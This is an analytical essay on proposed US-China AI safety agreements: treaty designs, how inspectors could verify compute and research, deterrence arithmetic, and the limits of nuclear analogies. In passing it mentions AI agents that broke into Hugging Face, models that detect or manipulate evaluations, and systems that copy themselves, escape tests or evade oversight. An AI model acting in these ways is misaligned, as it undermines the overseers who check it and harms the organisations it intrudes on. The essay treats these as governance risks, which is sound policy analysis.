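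China's foreign ministry says it wants the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Thorbecke notes that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators also suspect that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each country sees the other as the problem, according to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

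Trade officials now run the talks because they have the most regular and stable channel between the two governments, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. They also have something to exchange, since Washington controls the sale of chips that Chinese developers want. Thorbecke would rather keep AI safety out of the economic contest so that it isn't used as leverage. The AI talks could also collapse if the trade truce does, and Yang (2026) points out in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the September summit extended the truce by only two months.

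The warning channel could be useful long before any treaty. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel is much vaguer so far. Public statements do not identify who will staff it or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, investigators might have found the name of an OpenAI server and concluded that the United States was behind the attack. A call from Washington could have corrected this, but nobody in Washington or at OpenAI knew enough to make the call for nine days.

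Chinese researchers and companies are also discussing verification. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and several Western universities, calls for coordinated verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments and compare them over time. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position, and it leaves out military AI, which a rival government would probably most want to inspect.

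### Four designs for an agreement

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development could continue unless outside checks found the risk unacceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must slow or stop when those signs appear. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on research into more capable AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research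 Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Training above a set amount of computation, unless it passes audits of the model, the developer's security and its governance | A network of government testing institutes | The institutes can order a pause |
| Nuclear-style inspectorate | Frontier training that does not meet common standards | An international agency, first by remote monitoring and later by inspection | The country can no longer import advanced chips |
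| Warning signs with brakes | Specified development steps, once the agreed signs appear | Evaluators inside companies do part of the work; each government must also be able to detect cheating by the other | Costs high enough to make cheating a bad bet |
| Research ban | Research that advances frontier AI, alongside limits on chips | A technical body with staff from member countries | Each country punishes its own violators, perhaps with prison |

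The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of 10,000 on how much computation should trigger oversight, with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. One proposal would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 operations and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so even the highest oversight threshold would cover a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Any fixed threshold will also become too lenient as better methods produce more capable models with the same computation. One draft treaty would have its members meet at least once a year to revise the threshold.

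Someone must also bear the burden of proof. If developers had to show that a model is safe, almost nothing above the threshold could go ahead, because no existing test can certify safety. The institutes might be too late if they instead had to show that a model is dangerous. One researcher suggests tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a biological weapon with a model's help, but such a trial would be slow.

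The warning signs in Wagman's design include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual growth in computing power. Foreign governments can observe some of the growth in computing power, but most of the other signs are visible only inside a company and are hard to measure even there. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. If restrictions took effect at 2 times, the United States and China could each argue in good faith that they had not reached that threshold.

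The penalties look weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A threat to withhold chips works on a country that has to import them. American companies design most of the best chips. The United States already refuses to sell many of them to China, which makes some of its own, so China would have little more to lose. Offering China chips in return for inspections would probably influence it more, but the United States would have to accept that Chinese developers would become stronger.

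### What inspectors would check

Verification could focus on the hardware, on what it does, on the finished models or on the people.

| Object | Method | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Registers of chips, satellite images, power records, random counts | Counts and registers could start soon; tamper-proof features on chips need more research | How much computing power a country has, and where |
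| Training runs | Usage records, reviews of code, partial reruns of the training | Needs a good deal more research | Computation, methods and data |
| Models | Tests for unexplained gains in ability | Available, but results can only prompt an investigation | Strengths and weaknesses, including those of unreleased models |
| Research staff | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, resident auditors | Mostly ready | Research plans and employees' private lives |

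Very large training runs are hard to hide. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days and draw tens of megawatts. Satellites or power records would probably reveal a site that big, though they would not show what the site was being used for.

Inspectors could find out in several ways. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing. Another method would check a declared run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model during training. An inspector picks two successive copies, reruns the training between them with the declared code and data, and checks that the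 result matches the later copy. Scher thinks methods like this still need research before inspectors can rely on them.

Research is much harder to detect. According to a study Scher cites, developers came up with about half of the methods behind two leading models using fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power, or around 10^21 operations. Eight of those chips can do that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size worldwide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the people running a secret project would eventually want a big data centre. Inspectors could review training at the known big centres for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder to use the results of secret research there.

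People are a better source of evidence about hidden projects. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview the most likely suspects. A whistleblower programme could copy the one at the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Researchers who inform on a government would also need asylum, and their families might too. But this method will become less useful as AI takes over research, because a secret project may later need little more than chips, leaving hardly anyone to inform on it.

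Tests of finished models could support the other methods, although inspectors can test only the models they know about. If a country's models suddenly improve when its computing power has not grown, the country may be breaking the rules. Inspectors could not prove this from the scores alone, because nobody can predict very precisely how capable a model will be from the inputs used to train it, and some models now detect when they are being tested.

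### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A country has to reveal something to prove each of its claims. To show that it has no more than a certain number of chips, it has to let inspectors count them, which shows a rival where to aim a missile or a cyberattack. To show that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations, it has to reveal how long the chips ran, and so roughly how large its next model is. To show that the run used no banned methods, it has to let a person or a machine read the code, which may contain the developer's most valuable ideas. Inspections could also make the race more dangerous by revealing how close it is, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a team that knows its rival is close takes more risks.

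Arms control has dealt with similar problems. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed resident inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspectors examined what left the gates and did not need to see the production lines. An inspector at a data centre could likewise record the power going in and the traffic between groups of chips without reading the data.

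Scher suggests having an AI read the code and report only violations, such as a new training algorithm, so that no foreign inspector sees the rest. But the developer has to trust that the AI is not copying its secrets, and the inspector has to trust that it is reading all the code it is given and that nobody has tricked it. Each country would also suspect a back door in a reviewing model built by the other. The two countries could build the model together from an open-weight one and keep it on machines that neither can open alone. The inspector still couldn't be sure that the developer had handed over all its code.

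One precedent is discouraging. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that would measure material from nuclear weapons behind a barrier and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. The technology made good progress, but the governments never used it.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a country gains 10 units if it cheats undetected and loses 2 if inspectors catch it. (These figures, and the detection rate below, are invented.) If the chance of detection is p, the country's expected gain from cheating is 10 × (1 − p) − 2 × p. This is zero when p is 10/12, or about 83.3%, so the country expects to gain from cheating whenever the chance of detection is lower. If each inspection independently has a 20% chance of finding the violation, eight inspections together have a chance of 1 − 0.8^8, or 83.2%, which is just too low, and nine have a chance of 86.6%, which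 is enough.

Each inspection also reveals some of the inspected country's secrets. Suppose the country loses half a unit each time, and an honest country gains 4 units from the agreement. It would refuse nine inspections, because it would lose 4.5 units. But if the penalty for cheating were 10 units instead of 2, a 50% chance of detection would deter cheaters, and four inspections would be enough. An honest country would accept these, because it would lose only 2 units. Harsher penalties can therefore protect secrets by reducing the number of inspections needed.

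In practice, inspections are unlikely to be independent, because the same blind spot can make them all fail. If there is a 25% chance that the violation is at a site inspectors do not know about, no number of visits to known sites can raise the chance of detection above 75%, which is too low to deter cheating. If spies and whistleblowers have a separate 60% chance of exposing the project wherever it is, seven inspections are again enough to deter it. This supports Scher's view that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective check on secret projects.

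The example also assumes that a country loses its gain from cheating if inspectors catch it. If they arrive after training has finished, the country may keep the model and face only the penalty, which leaves it 8 units ahead even if detection is certain. Inspectors therefore need to find a violation within weeks, and the agreement has to specify what happens to any model trained in violation of it.

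The size of the penalty is another weak point, since the United States and China are hard to punish and other countries depend on both. The size of the gain is also a weak point, because a government that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world may value cheating at 100 units. If the penalty is 2 units, deterring that government would require a 98% chance of detection, which would take 18 independent inspections.

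Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest country. If each inspection has a 5% chance of a false alarm, nine inspections have a 37% chance of producing at least one. An agreement with a heavy automatic penalty could collapse over a mistake, so it needs a second stage in which the accused country can explain itself before anyone acts. The added delay also helps a country that really is cheating.

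### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Belfield answers three objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that governments do not agree about the danger of AI, whereas in 1957 they agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that the main powers already see frontier AI as a security problem and that testing will give them better evidence. The second is that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield responds that training AI takes enormous physical equipment and that many steps in its supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The third is that the IAEA has failed, to which Belfield replies that most assessments consider it a success.

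The answer to the objection that software is intangible works for training but is weak for everything else. Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model can be copied by a thief in hours, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computation, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made this unnecessary. The evidence about small experiments suggests that any control on large data centres would already miss part of the research.

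The IAEA's record also shows the limits of inspecting only declared sites. During the 1980s it regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though according to Scher no member has used this right.

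The NPT is also a poor model for these two countries. Its inspections mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, and the United States and China are among the five countries it allows to keep theirs. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match, because the two rivals capped their arsenals and inspected each other. But China has never accepted a treaty that caps its nuclear weapons and lets foreigners count them.

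Yang prefers to compare AI to a pathogen rather than a missile. An outbreak threatens every country wherever it begins, and so does an AI agent that escapes from a test, so the comparison makes a good case for the warning channel. It is less helpful for dealing with a government that builds something dangerous on purpose. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it.

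### Whether politics allows it

In their report for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues consider an enforceable agreement politically untenable for both countries at present. They do not expect China to let outsiders inspect its models, and they think competition between the two countries has stalled talks on global governance. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, adds that both powers are beginning to recognize the strategic value of their leading models and guard them closely. Leicht thinks researchers have made verification more technically feasible but not "above reproach in a highly paranoid international environment".

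Leicht argues that a treaty takes years to negotiate, and that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is in the meantime. The EU AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. When AI became politically important, national leaders reopened compromises their officials had already made, and the law almost failed. The same could easily happen to a treaty that starts with one set of worries. Leicht therefore expects narrow deals after a shock, like the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, and wants experts to prepare short, separable texts that leaders could adopt during a crisis.

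Wagman is more hopeful, arguing that the two countries will not agree about surveillance, censorship or military AI, but that neither benefits if a system copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone start an epidemic. They could therefore agree on when to slow AI development without agreeing on how fast it should otherwise go. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that an agreement only has to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is the rational choice. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which works in a similar way against money laundering. Governments assess one another, and the organisation lists those that fall short, which makes banks wary of dealing with them.

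Wagman is right that rivals can reach an agreement without trusting each other. Washington and Moscow limited their missiles while each suspected the other of cheating. But they relied on inspection, which both Leicht and Wilkinson et al. think the United States and China will refuse. Talks have resumed, so "standstill" is now too strong a word for the diplomacy, but the talks have not yet produced any evidence that either country would let the other's inspectors in.

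In a small trial, each country could let the other's experts verify a training run at one declared data centre. The run would use a published open-weight model and public data, so neither country would have much to lose. The experts would learn how often their methods miss a violation and how often they raise a false alarm. The deterrence example used invented figures for both rates. If either government refused even a trial this limited, the pessimists' case would be much stronger.

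### Open-weight models and countries outside the agreement

Open-weight models are a problem for all of these designs because everyone can see when a developer publishes one, but nobody can recall the copies. In the deterrence example, a country that gains 10 units by publishing a banned model keeps that gain even when caught, so only a penalty of more than 10 units would deter it. An agreement would have to require tests before publication and set a level of ability above which developers keep the weights private.

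This rule would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. Beijing would probably want something in return. But it would also have its own reason to accept, because people who want to attack China can download the models too.

Open-weight models could also defeat a research ban. Once a model is good enough to do AI research by itself, anyone with its weights and some unmonitored chips can continue the research in secret. Stealing a model's weights would have the same result, and Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced government. But open-weight models are also the easiest to verify, because foreign testers can examine them without permission and spot a suspicious jump in ability.

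Other countries could undermine an agreement by building frontier models or by renting data centres to companies that want to avoid inspectors. Belfield proposes selling advanced chips only to countries whose regulation the new agency has approved, and offering members research help and access to AI in return. The NPT made a similar bargain, promising peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. Most developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology, so the two powers could jointly impose such terms on nearly every country.

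Countries that receive the chips might well see this as two rich countries protecting their lead. After the June export order, they also have reason to doubt that the United States would keep supplying them. Some would look for another source of chips, and each factory outside the agreement would weaken the threat of a cut-off. Smugglers already get around the existing export controls, so Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and tracking it from the factory to the data centre, with random audits along the way. If 5,000 chips went missing, inspectors would know whom to question, even if they didn't know where the chips were.
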